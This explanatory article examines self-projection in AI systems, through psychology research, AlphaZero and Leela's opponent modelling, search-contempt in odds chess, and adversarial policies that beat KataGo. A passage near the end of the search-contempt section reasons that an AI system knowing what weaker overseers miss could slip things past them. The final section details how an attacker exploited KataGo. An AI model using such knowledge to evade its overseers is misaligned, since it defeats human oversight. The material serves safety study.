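# AI systems that model their overseers as copies of themselves

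## What does it mean to model another agent as a copy of oneself?

An AI system that deals with others has to predict what they will do. One simple way is to assume they will do what the system itself would do in their place. Psychologists call this projection when people do it. The clearest examples in AI are programs that learned a game by playing against copies of themselves. Projection becomes a safety question when the other party is the person or program that supervises the system. Researchers have measured projection many times in people and in games, but far less often in AI systems under supervision, so claims about that case rest largely on inference.

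A Go program trained by self-play learns from games in which both sides are copies of itself, current or past. Its core is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the rule is a neural network. To judge a move, the program looks ahead through the likely replies, a technique called tree search, and it uses its own policy to predict those replies. In effect, it computes what it would play from the other side. This method was sound in training because the opponent was the same network or a recent version of it. Against a person, the prediction is a guess, because the person may never consider the reply the program has computed, or may play one to which the program gives a probability near zero.

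An agent's opponent model is whatever it uses to predict another party's actions, whether that party is a rival or a partner. The Go program's opponent model is its own policy with the colours swapped. Self-projection means predicting another party from one's own policy, knowledge or preferences, so that the errors follow one's own traits. For example, a program that undervalues a certain kind of attack will also fail to predict that attack from others. The definition depends only on where the prediction comes from, so the Go program needs no belief that its opponent resembles it and may have no separate representation of the opponent.

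An overseer is the person or AI system that checks, approves, corrects or stops another AI system. Suppose a coding agent has to predict whether a reviewer will accept a change. It could use what this reviewer has rejected before, or it could review the change itself and predict that the reviewer will reach the same verdict. The second method goes wrong when the reviewer knows less than the agent or cares about different things.

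### Simulation and theory

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to predict their actions from that. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how people do this, and one side holds that people do something close to what the Go program does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) sets out the two main accounts of how people model other minds. According to theory-theory, people reason from a tacit body of general laws about minds. One such law might be that someone who wants an outcome, and believes an action will bring it about, will decide on that action, other things being equal. Simulation theory does without most of these laws. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move imagines being in the opponent's position with the opponent's aims, makes a decision, and attributes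 it to the opponent. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an early and influential defender. Gordon attributes the ability to a procedure rather than a store of knowledge. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared theory-theory to predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather by calculating from aerodynamics, and simulation theory to building a model of the plane and testing it. In simulation theory, the predictor's own mind serves as the model, so none has to be built.

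Daniel Dennett objected that simulation still depends on theory. A person who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can imagine only what her knowledge of physics supplies, and Dennett saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble one another in ways that they don't resemble bridges. If two systems are alike in the relevant respects, running the process in one shows what the other would produce, without any theory of how the process works.

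That reply depends entirely on how alike the two agents are. A Go program and its exact copy are completely alike, but it is an open question whether a language model is like the engineer who reviews its work. The two may well be alike in some judgements, such as whether a sum is right, and not in others, such as whether a risk is worth taking.

Simulation theory also predicts a characteristic mistake. Its defenders hold that people attribute their own mental states to others by default. Someone who thinks candidate A is clearly the better choice will expect an acquaintance to vote for A too, unless something about the acquaintance makes her doubt it. To adjust for the difference, she has to keep her own preferences out of the simulation, which simulation theorists call quarantining. This takes effort, and when it fails, she learns only what she would do in the acquaintance's place.

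The standard example is the curse of knowledge, in which people fail to set aside what they know when they predict someone who knows less. Psychologists have a classic test for the same error in children. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Four-year-olds generally answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while three-year-olds generally say the box, where they know the ball is. Psychologists still dispute how much that failure reveals, since much younger infants seem surprised when an actor searches in a place that doesn't fit the actor's false belief.

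Most philosophers in the field now expect some mixture of the two accounts to prove correct, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the evidence too weak to say in what proportions. Designers of AI systems can choose how a system models other agents, a choice people don't have about their own minds. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes two design principles: a machine with no evidence about another agent should simulate that agent with its own thinking process, and it should keep updating its models from experience. It is harder to know whether a system that starts from itself will then adjust far enough. Psychologists have been measuring this adjustment in people for half a century.

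### The false consensus effect

In a classic study, *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. Each student then estimated what percentage of others would agree. The average estimate was 62.2% among students who had agreed and 33.0% among those who had refused. For the "Repent" sign alone, the estimates were 63.5% and 23.3%.

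The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own choice or opinion. Strictly, Ross and his colleagues measured a difference between two groups' estimates. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he will give a higher number than people who would never try it. The researchers gave each of 320 students one of four short stories, about a traffic fine or a group term paper for instance. In all four, the students who preferred an option thought it was more popular than the other students did. On a list of 34 personal traits, habits and expectations, 32 differences went the same way, though none of the differences for everyday activities such as playing tennis was statistically significant. In 2018 the large replication project Many Labs 2 tested the effect again and found the same link between people's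 choices and their estimates.

Students also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of people whose choices differed from their own. Those who refused to wear the sandwich board, for example, inferred more about a student who had agreed than about one who had refused. A person who projects will tend to attribute a departure from her prediction to the other party's character, and so may not notice a fault in the prediction.

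### When one's own choice is good evidence

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected to the word "false" in "false consensus effect". He argued that a person's own choice is data about the population she belongs to, and sometimes the only data she has, so it would be a mistake to ignore it.

Let p be the share of people who would say yes to some request, and suppose that a student has no idea what p is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is a uniform prior, with density 1 everywhere. She then observes one fact, that she would say yes herself. If she is a typical member of the population, the chance of that observation was p. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by p and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The new density is 2p, which statisticians call a Beta(2,1) distribution, and its mean is

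∫₀¹ p · 2p dp = 2/3.

A student who would say no gets the density 2(1 − p), with mean 1/3. The two students started with the same prior and both reasoned correctly, yet their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, compared with a gap of 29 points in the sandwich-board study.

Dawes (1999) pointed out that correlation runs both ways. If the overall frequency of a behaviour helps to predict what an individual will do, then what an individual does helps to estimate the overall frequency, and that individual can be oneself. For the same reason, Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) define projection in a way that leaves open whether it is a mistake. In their sense, someone projects if her own type leads her to assign a higher probability than the prior to another person sharing it. This is rational whenever her type is informative about the other person's.

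Projection can even be the main source of people's accuracy in predicting others. *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) examined the standard view that projection hurts prediction, weighing its costs and benefits. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, later asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, and what share of the public would agree. The average correlation between the students' estimates and the true shares was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 after Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Most people are in the majority on most questions, so guessing that others agree is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else.

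This argument holds only if the predictor is something like a random draw from the population in question and lacks better information. A student predicting other students roughly meets the first condition. A Go program facing a human player does not. A language model predicting its overseer does not appear to meet it either, although training on a vast amount of human writing gives the model some connection to the human population.

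### What happens when better information arrives

Krueger and Clement accepted Dawes's logic but disputed that people follow it. A student who treats her own answer as a sample of one should give it exactly as much weight as the answer of any other person picked at random. They showed 97 students how one other person, supposedly drawn at random from a database, had responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". The other person's answer shifted the students' final estimates by 9.5 points, while their own answer shifted them by 21.2.

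Krueger and Clement gave students much more information in their next experiment. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked how many participants had agreed to wear the sign. They then asked the students to imagine meeting one participant who had agreed, then hearing of three, and finally of twenty, all of whom had agreed. Under Dawes's calculation, the correct estimate after k yeses in n answers is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has seen m other people's answers should therefore let her own answer move her estimate by 1/(m + 3), which is a third if she has seen none and about 4.3 percentage points if she has seen twenty.

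At the start, the estimates of students who said they would wear the sign and those who said they would not differed by 19.8 points, less than the formula allows. After twenty unanimous reports, they still differed by 14.9 points, more than three times what it allows. Even after being told that twenty out of twenty students had agreed, the reluctant students estimated that 52% of all students would. People came to give their own choice too much weight because they hardly reduced that weight as they learned what others had chosen.

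Some of the Brown students who judged the 40 statements read an explanation of the bias first, some saw the true figure after every estimate, and some had both. None of this reduced their tendency to overestimate how many people agreed with them. More recently, a preregistered study of 1,005 people, *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus*, found that liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated consensus within their own group.

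The subtitle of Krueger and Clement's paper goes too far in calling the bias "ineradicable". In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, the economists Engelmann and Strobel (2001) paid people for accurate estimates and in half of the rounds showed them what others had chosen. In those rounds people gave their own choice too little weight. In a follow-up at the University of Bonn, *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) found that having to make a simple deduction was enough to bring the bias back. Students in groups of four each decided whether to have a lottery run in their group, then estimated how many of twelve students in other groups had chosen one, with 15 euros for an exact answer. Some saw directly how many lotteries their group had chosen. Others saw only their own payoff, from which they could deduce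 the same number. For example, a student who had chosen the lottery and received 16 euros could infer that exactly one of the other three had chosen it too. When students saw the number directly, estimates leaned away from their own choice in all but one of the groups. When they had to deduce it, estimates leaned towards their own choice in every group.

Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the error comes from how people process information and has little to do with egocentrism. Their experiments do not quite refute Krueger and Clement, whose students could see the reports of twenty others and still stuck to their own answers, but those students were not paid for accuracy and the reports were hypothetical. Taken together, the studies suggest a default that people can set aside when good evidence is in front of them and they have a reason to use it, but return to when the evidence takes even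 a little work to extract. That is close to what simulation theorists would expect if adjustment takes effort. If AI systems behave similarly, which none of these experiments tested, then having information about an overseer in the record would not be enough unless the system also used it.

### Telling projection from its lookalikes

A prediction may match the predictor's own choice because she assumes the other agent is rational, rather than because she is projecting. A chess player may expect a certain reply because she has worked out that it is the best one. Economists do the same when they assume that everyone is rational, and a forecaster can assume this of others while knowing that she falls short of it herself. The difference shows when the predictor's own choice is a poor one. A player with a weakness for bringing her queen out early is projecting if she expects early queen attacks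 from her opponents, but assuming rationality if she expects the sound developing move that she never plays herself. Projection and assumed rationality are harder to tell apart in a program, since one network may produce both its habits and its estimate of the best move, in which case an error in the network affects both.

The prediction may also be correct because the other party is similar. The students who agreed to wear the sandwich board guessed that 62% of students would agree, and 60% did. This doesn't show that they had insight into their peers, because the students who refused had the same experience of Stanford and guessed 33%. Those who agreed happened to be in the majority. Accurate predictions are therefore compatible with pure projection, and a program that predicts its opponents well may do so only because all the opponents it has met are like itself.

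What exposes projection is variation in the predictor. Hold the other party's true behaviour fixed, and ask whether the prediction still moves with the predictor's own choice. As an equation:

prediction = a + b(own choice) + c(true rate)

Own choice is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true rate is the share of the other party's choices that are yes, and a is a constant that captures any general tendency to guess high or low. A perfect forecaster has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A positive b indicates projection. In the sandwich-board study, everyone estimated the behaviour of the same population, so the true rate did not vary and b is 62.2 minus 33.0, or 29.2 points.

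A single question is not enough to estimate c, because the true rate has to vary. The behavioural science blog Data Colada describes a grocery version of the study that covers many products. Shoppers who had just bought laundry detergent estimated that 69% of others had bought it too, while those who had not bought it estimated 29%. The blog plots such estimates for each product against the share of shoppers who actually bought it. The true rate matters because a well-informed shopper will predict that others buy a popular product such as milk, and will probably have bought it herself. Her purchases and predictions would therefore correlate even without projection, and the term c removes that part of the correlation.

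Because of Dawes's argument, a b above zero does not prove a mistake. With a uniform prior and no other data, b should be one third. Showing that b is excessive requires comparing it with what the predictor's information would justify. Assuming rationality, by contrast, gives a b of zero on questions that have a best answer, provided that the predictors being compared agree on that answer.

Some of b may come from people interpreting the same question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports that people who chose differently had also interpreted the options differently, and that the false consensus effect was larger when the question left more room for interpretation. Experimenters can limit the role of interpretation by assigning the choice, as Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) did with language models in *People will agree what I think*, though an assigned choice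 may not influence a prediction in the way a free one does.

The test cannot separate b from c, however much data there is, when the other party is an exact copy of the predictor, because the predictor's own probability of saying yes then always equals the other's true rate. A predictor that has learned how the other party behaves will score the same as one that only consults its own policy. An agent that trains only against its current self learns under these conditions.

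## How does self-play build an opponent model out of the agent's own policy?

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It always used its latest network for both sides, so its opponent in training was an exact copy. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, had generated its training games with the best version of itself so far. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and no human games. After four hours of training at chess, it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and the fully trained version later played 100 games against Stockfish without losing one.

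### One network for both players

The network takes a board position as input. Its policy head outputs the policy's probability for every possible move, and its value head outputs a value, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Silver and colleagues always presented the board to AlphaZero's network from the side of the player to move. To predict a reply, AlphaZero therefore takes the position its own move would produce, turns the board around and runs the network again. The network outputs the move probabilities AlphaZero would have if it were playing the opponent's side. AlphaZero has no second network for opponents and no input identifying the opponent.

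At each turn of a training game, the program runs 800 simulations, which are short trial games inside the search tree, and counts how often they pass through each available move. The shares of these visits make up a list, π, and the program picks its move at random in proportion to them. Then it does the same for the other side. When the game ends, with result z, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the following quantity for the positions that came up:

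(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted result v and the actual one. The second, a sum over the moves a, is smallest when the policy p equals the visit shares π. The third penalizes large weights, and k is a small constant.

The second term trains the policy to predict the move the program will choose after searching. The program chooses its opponent's moves in the same way, so in learning to predict itself it also learns to predict its opponent. The value head learns from the results of games in which AlphaZero plays both sides, so its estimates also assume an opponent that plays like AlphaZero. Games in which an amateur plays one side may end quite differently. For chess, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero this way on 44 million games.

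### How the search chooses a reply

The root of the search tree is the current position, and each position that could follow is a node. A simulation moves down from the root, choosing a move at every node, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, gets the network's value for it, and averages this value into the record of every move along the path.

At each node, the simulation takes the move a with the highest score under a rule called PUCT. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives it in the form that AlphaGo Zero used:

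score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P(a) is the move's prior, the probability the policy head gives it before any search. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves at that node. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The search tries moves with high priors early. As a move's visits increase, the second term shrinks, and further visits depend more on its average value.

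The search applies the same rule at the opponent's nodes. P still comes from the agent's own policy head and the values from its own value head, with the board viewed from the opponent's side, so at first the search predicts that the opponent will play as the agent would. As visits accumulate, it concentrates on whichever reply looks best for the opponent, gradually shifting from projecting the agent's habits onto the opponent towards assuming the opponent is rational. But the search still uses the agent's own network to evaluate the replies, and the network's priors determine which replies it examines.

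### A reply the program would never play

Suppose the search has reached a position where the opponent is to move. There is an obvious main move, worth 0.10 to the opponent, and there is also a refutation, a reply that wrecks the agent's whole plan. The agent would almost never play this reply itself, so its policy gives it a prior of 0.0005, and the main move has the remaining 0.9995. An untried move starts with a value of 0, and c is 1.5. The search first tries the refutation when

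1.5 × 0.0005 × √N > 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.9995 × √N / (1 + N)

Until then the main move has received every visit, which is why its own count in the last term is N. The two scores develop like this:

| Visits to the position | Score of the main move | Score of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.248 | 0.008 |
| 800 | 0.153 | 0.021 |
| 20,000 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 21,600 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The search first tries the refutation after about 21,600 visits to this position. During training, each AlphaZero search runs 800 simulations across the whole tree. Even if all 800 went through this position, to be tried once a reply would need a prior of about 0.0036, seven times the refutation's.

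The value head's estimate then determines how soon the search returns to the refutation. If the value head correctly rates the resulting position as excellent for the opponent, the refutation's average value rises sharply and the search returns to it at once. If the value head wrongly returns −0.2, the refutation's score drops and the search doesn't return to it until roughly 648,000 visits. Because one network supplies both the prior and the value, a reply with too low a prior may well get an inaccurate value too.

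Silver and colleagues partly remedied this in training by adding random noise to the priors at the root of each search. When a training game actually reaches the opponent's turn, that position becomes the root of a new search, and the noise may favour the neglected reply. If the reply's prior rises from 0.0005 to 0.02, the formula first selects it after about 80 visits. If the reply proves strong, it takes a larger share of π, and the next round of training raises its prior for good. This works only for positions that come up in training games, and the noise doesn't change the priors at the opponent's nodes further down the tree.

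### What makes the assumption safe in training

During training, neglecting the refutation barely hurts a program's results, because its opponent is a copy of itself that will neglect it too. A program that used thousands of search visits to guard against the refutation would waste them.

Game theory offers a further reassurance. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when she plays strategy x and her opponent plays y. A pair of strategies x\* and y\* is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In particular, the opponent can't lower the first player's result by abandoning y\*, so

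u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) for every strategy y.

The right-hand side is the value of the game, the result under perfect play. A player who uses x\* therefore gets at least that value against any opponent, including those unlike any she has met. Exploitability measures how far a best-responding opponent can push a fixed policy's result below the value of the game, and for x\* it is zero. If self-play reached an exact equilibrium, the agent could be completely wrong about its opponent and still get at least the value of the game.

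Rock-paper-scissors shows how much an equilibrium strategy gives up in return for safety, and Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses the game to explain the chess engine discussed below. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which is unexploitable and breaks even on average against every opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper would win a quarter of a point per round on average. But a player who always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

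An equilibrium is also hard to reach through self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response to its latest strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and never settles on playing each a third of the time. In chess and Go, training covers a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and researchers have beaten even KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting weaknesses that ordinary self-play had not fixed.

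The guarantee is also useless in some positions. A chess player who starts without her queen loses to perfect play whatever she does, so the theory gives her no reason to prefer a move that sets her opponent a difficult problem to one that makes the opponent's win easy. Her only chance is that the opponent will make a mistake, and to exploit that chance she needs some idea of which mistakes the opponent is likely to make.

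### Odds chess

In odds chess, the stronger player starts with a piece missing, so that a weaker opponent has a fair chance. It is the cleanest test available of what happens when an engine treats its opponent as a copy of itself, because the handicap makes sense only if the opponent is not one. According to Joshi, even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds before 2023. (Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%, and a strong club player has around 2000.)

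Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, changed this. Volunteers built the open-source engine on AlphaZero's method. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes their first step, a setting called contempt. The user enters the difference in rating between the players, and the engine adjusts its estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss. For knight odds, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 and a gap of 250 points. Contempt raises the estimated results against a weaker opponent, but it doesn't change the policy, and the search still gives her strong replies, including tactics that a player of her rating would miss.

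Contempt worked well enough when Leela was missing one knight. With larger handicaps its play deteriorated, especially without its bishops. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says the network "seemed to hallucinate" them back onto the board. The cause was probably more the unfamiliar positions than the opponent, since in an ordinary game a bishop rarely disappears while the pawns around it are still on their starting squares.

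### Replacing the copy with a human-like opponent

In chess, a self-play engine can make a fair first guess at a person's move by assuming the person will play what it would play, since in many positions everyone finds the same move. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that versions of Leela match the human move about 43% of the time, and Stockfish about 38%. Maia, a network trained on human games from the chess site Lichess, predicts the exact move up to 53% of the time. That is only ten points better than Leela, although those ten points may include many of the mistakes that matter most to a player who is a piece down.

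Leela's developers used Maia and similar networks as training opponents. The developer Kolby Mcgowan explained the method in December 2025 in Kaufman's forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network starts each game missing a piece and plays against a human-like network, and the two never swap colours. The new network learns from these games to play at odds as one colour and to play like a human as the other. When its search reaches one of the opponent's nodes, the policy head supplies the moves a person is likely to make, and the search can look for moves that people tend to miss. The architecture is still AlphaZero's, but the policy at the opponent's nodes no longer predicts the agent's own moves.

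The opponent model in such a network depends on colour. White was always the stronger side in training, so to give odds as Black, Leela needs a modified program that swaps the colours before the network evaluates the position.

The retraining took only 100,000 to 500,000 games, because the developers started from a network that already played well. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The best earlier result by any engine at comparable speed was Komodo Dragon's, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches against grandmasters. The improvement may not come entirely from a better picture of the opponent, because the new network had also seen hundreds of thousands of positions with a piece missing and had learned how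 to play them.

### Search-contempt

A change Joshi made to the search gives cleaner evidence. Beyond a certain point, odds engines played worse the longer they searched. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes Leela's odds bots, wrote in January 2025 in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that tests showed more time per move would have hurt Leela in that match.

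As the search goes on, PUCT examines the opponent's options as thoroughly as the agent's own and finds the good replies. The engine then rejects a trap that would catch nearly every human player, because it assumes the opponent will find the right reply. When it is a queen down, it therefore gives up its best practical chances and plays the solid moves it would choose against an equal, which don't help it recover.

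Joshi's method, search-contempt, changes how the search chooses replies at the opponent's nodes. It uses PUCT there as usual until a node has had a set number of visits. It then freezes the frequencies with which it has tried each reply, and on every later visit it draws a reply at random with those frequencies, however good or bad the replies turn out to be. At the agent's own nodes, it uses PUCT throughout. If the visit limit at the opponent's nodes is infinite, the method is ordinary search.

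Suppose the limit is 40 visits, and that by then the search has tried a natural recapture 24 times, a retreat 12 times and a sharp counterattack 4 times. Deeper analysis establishes that these replies are worth +0.6, +0.4 and −0.9 to the agent. Ordinary search moves nearly all its later visits to the counterattack and values the agent's plan at close to −0.9. Search-contempt keeps the proportions and gets

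0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.39

so the agent goes ahead, on the assumption that an opponent of this strength will miss the counterattack nine times out of ten. And it can spend as long as it likes working out how to punish the other two replies.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
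|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Increasing the search from 800 nodes to 20,000 made the engine's results almost ten percentage points worse with ordinary search and 24 points better with search-contempt. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games or the visit limit, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the 56-point gap between the two methods at 20,000 nodes is far too wide to be luck unless the match was very short. Before search-contempt, Leela's developers had to cap the search at about 800 nodes for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. More search began to hurt the engine's play soonest at the largest handicap, where a fair opponent is weakest and least like the engine.

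The new search went live on Lichess at the end of February 2025. In *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, Kaufman (2025) told players that the engine could now search more deeply without its play suffering from the good moves it found for the other side. Joshi estimates the gain against people online at about 150 rating points, which would raise the expected score in an even match from 50% to 70%.

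A better model of a weaker opponent thus made an already superhuman chess player considerably more effective against that opponent. This is worrying for oversight. An AI system that wanted to get something past a less capable overseer might not try if it assumed she would catch whatever it would catch itself. Better information about what overseers miss would remove that restraint. This is an inference, since none of the chess experiments involved an overseer and chess players are open adversaries under fixed rules, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything peculiar to chess.

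Search-contempt still involves some self-projection, though. The frozen frequencies come from the agent's own network, so if that network was trained by ordinary self-play, the imagined opponent is a copy of the agent that searches less and has the same blind spots. The refutation with a prior of 0.0005 would never get into the frozen list, and further searching would not add it. Leela's bots avoid some of this problem because their networks learned the opponent's moves from human-like play.

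### Results against people

In 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played 16 blitz games at knight odds against one of the upgraded bots. He won one, drew two and lost 13, according to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* Other players from the world's top fifty had scored 4% against the same version.

Blitz favours a computer, because people have no time to check for tricks. On 29 November 2025, 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played Leela at a slower pace, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela, moving at blitz speed and playing up to a dozen games at once, won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, and Leela's result corresponds to a rating of 2321. Every player who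 beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, and some who lost had over 90%. The rook-odds network was a year old by then, and the recent progress at rook odds had come from the search.

In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. After several days and hundreds more games, Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14. Xiong, who had lost on the first day, said that earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped a great deal.

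Leela's style in these games follows from its model of the opponent. Lichess notes that it avoids exchanging pieces even when this makes its position objectively worse, and that it aims for pawn structures that people rarely see. An equally strong opponent would probably exploit both habits.

### Errors in the opponent model

An engine can also model its opponent as too weak. Mcgowan reports that a low limit on the opponent's visits caused blunders because the search missed replies that a person would find. The developers now split the computation between ordinary search, which catches the worst errors, and sampling from the frozen frequencies, with the sampled share growing as the search continues. Even so, Mcgowan says, the search eventually finds replies that defeat its own tricks and stops trying them.

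The bot also doesn't adjust to each opponent. In Jerusalem, Leela played as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50% at rook odds. When the opening went badly, it often allowed a draw by repetition, which is a good result against an opponent of that strength. Weaker players took the draw and stronger ones played on, so Leela's results corresponded to a higher rating against the titled players, 2417, than against the field as a whole. The players scored only 29% at rook odds, so the model overrated the field, and Leela gave up winning chances against the weaker players as a result.

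Joshi also tried search-contempt in ordinary chess, with two copies playing each other from the normal starting position. With a limit of five visits, each copy treated the other as a very shallow searcher and set traps for it, and games with a winner became roughly as common as draws. In one game, White advanced a pawn to reach a position that the raw network scored as level, at 0.004, but a deeper search scored as close to lost, at −0.82. Ordinary search would have avoided this position. Such positions therefore seldom come up in normal self-play, and the network gets little chance to correct its scores for them. Joshi therefore suggests using search-contempt to generate training games, and likens this to the network attacking its own misjudgements. The paper compares the games but doesn't train a new network on them.

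## Can an opponent exploit an agent that was trained only against itself?

In Joshi's experiment, two copies of a chess engine exposed each other's misjudgements by setting traps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate program to do this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Their program loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even at settings where KataGo plays far better than any person.

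### Training the attacker

In the game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Outside the game, it can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it can't read the network's weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who owns a copy of a program has it. KataGo doesn't learn from the games.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker with a method they call victim-play, because ordinary self-play would teach it to beat itself. In victim-play, the attacker plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from positions where it is to move, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker's network started from random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to the next version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Finally,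 it played the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

They also changed the tree search, because the attacker's own policy would predict KataGo's replies poorly. In adversarial tree search, the attacker chooses moves at its own nodes in the usual way, but at KataGo's nodes it runs KataGo's network and samples a move from the output probabilities. This basic version underestimates KataGo because it leaves out KataGo's search. A recursive version runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's nodes, which is accurate but usually takes far too much computation.

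During a game, both programs use KataGo's network to predict their opponent's moves. This is the right network for the attacker, since its opponent is KataGo, but KataGo is using it to predict an opponent that plays nothing like KataGo.

### Passing too early

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used, each player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only her stones enclose.

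The first attacker trained against KataGo walls off one corner and scatters stray stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could capture these stones if it kept playing, but it passes. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. The attacker gets full points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for its much larger areas because they still contain enemy stones.

Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost to its opponent in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before KataGo lost by 86.

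KataGo had trained under the rules by which it lost, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional features that make it play more like a person. Its loss was therefore more than a technicality, even though two people would agree at the end that the stray stones were lost and take them off the board.

Training the pass attack took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which is roughly as strong as a weak professional. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. The recursive search, which predicted KataGo's moves more accurately, raised it to 88%, but won only 8% of games when KataGo used 16 visits. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had useful moves left, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

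### Capturing a ring

They repeated the training against KataGo with the new rule in place. The second attacker found a different weakness, one that survives a great deal of search. A Go expert on the team went through a typical game, in which the attacker had White and KataGo made 1,600 visits per move:

1. White opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chances is over 90%.
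2. At move 20, White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, meaning that it can't escape capture. White's other stones stay near the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.
3. Black's stones close around the small group until they form a ring that joins up with itself.
4. From move 74, White slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and Black mostly plays elsewhere.
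5. Until White's move 189, Black can still save the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. After it, the ring is lost, and the game with it.

KataGo's value head typically estimates a chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
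| No search, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096, without it | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million, without it | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million, without it | 72% | 50 |

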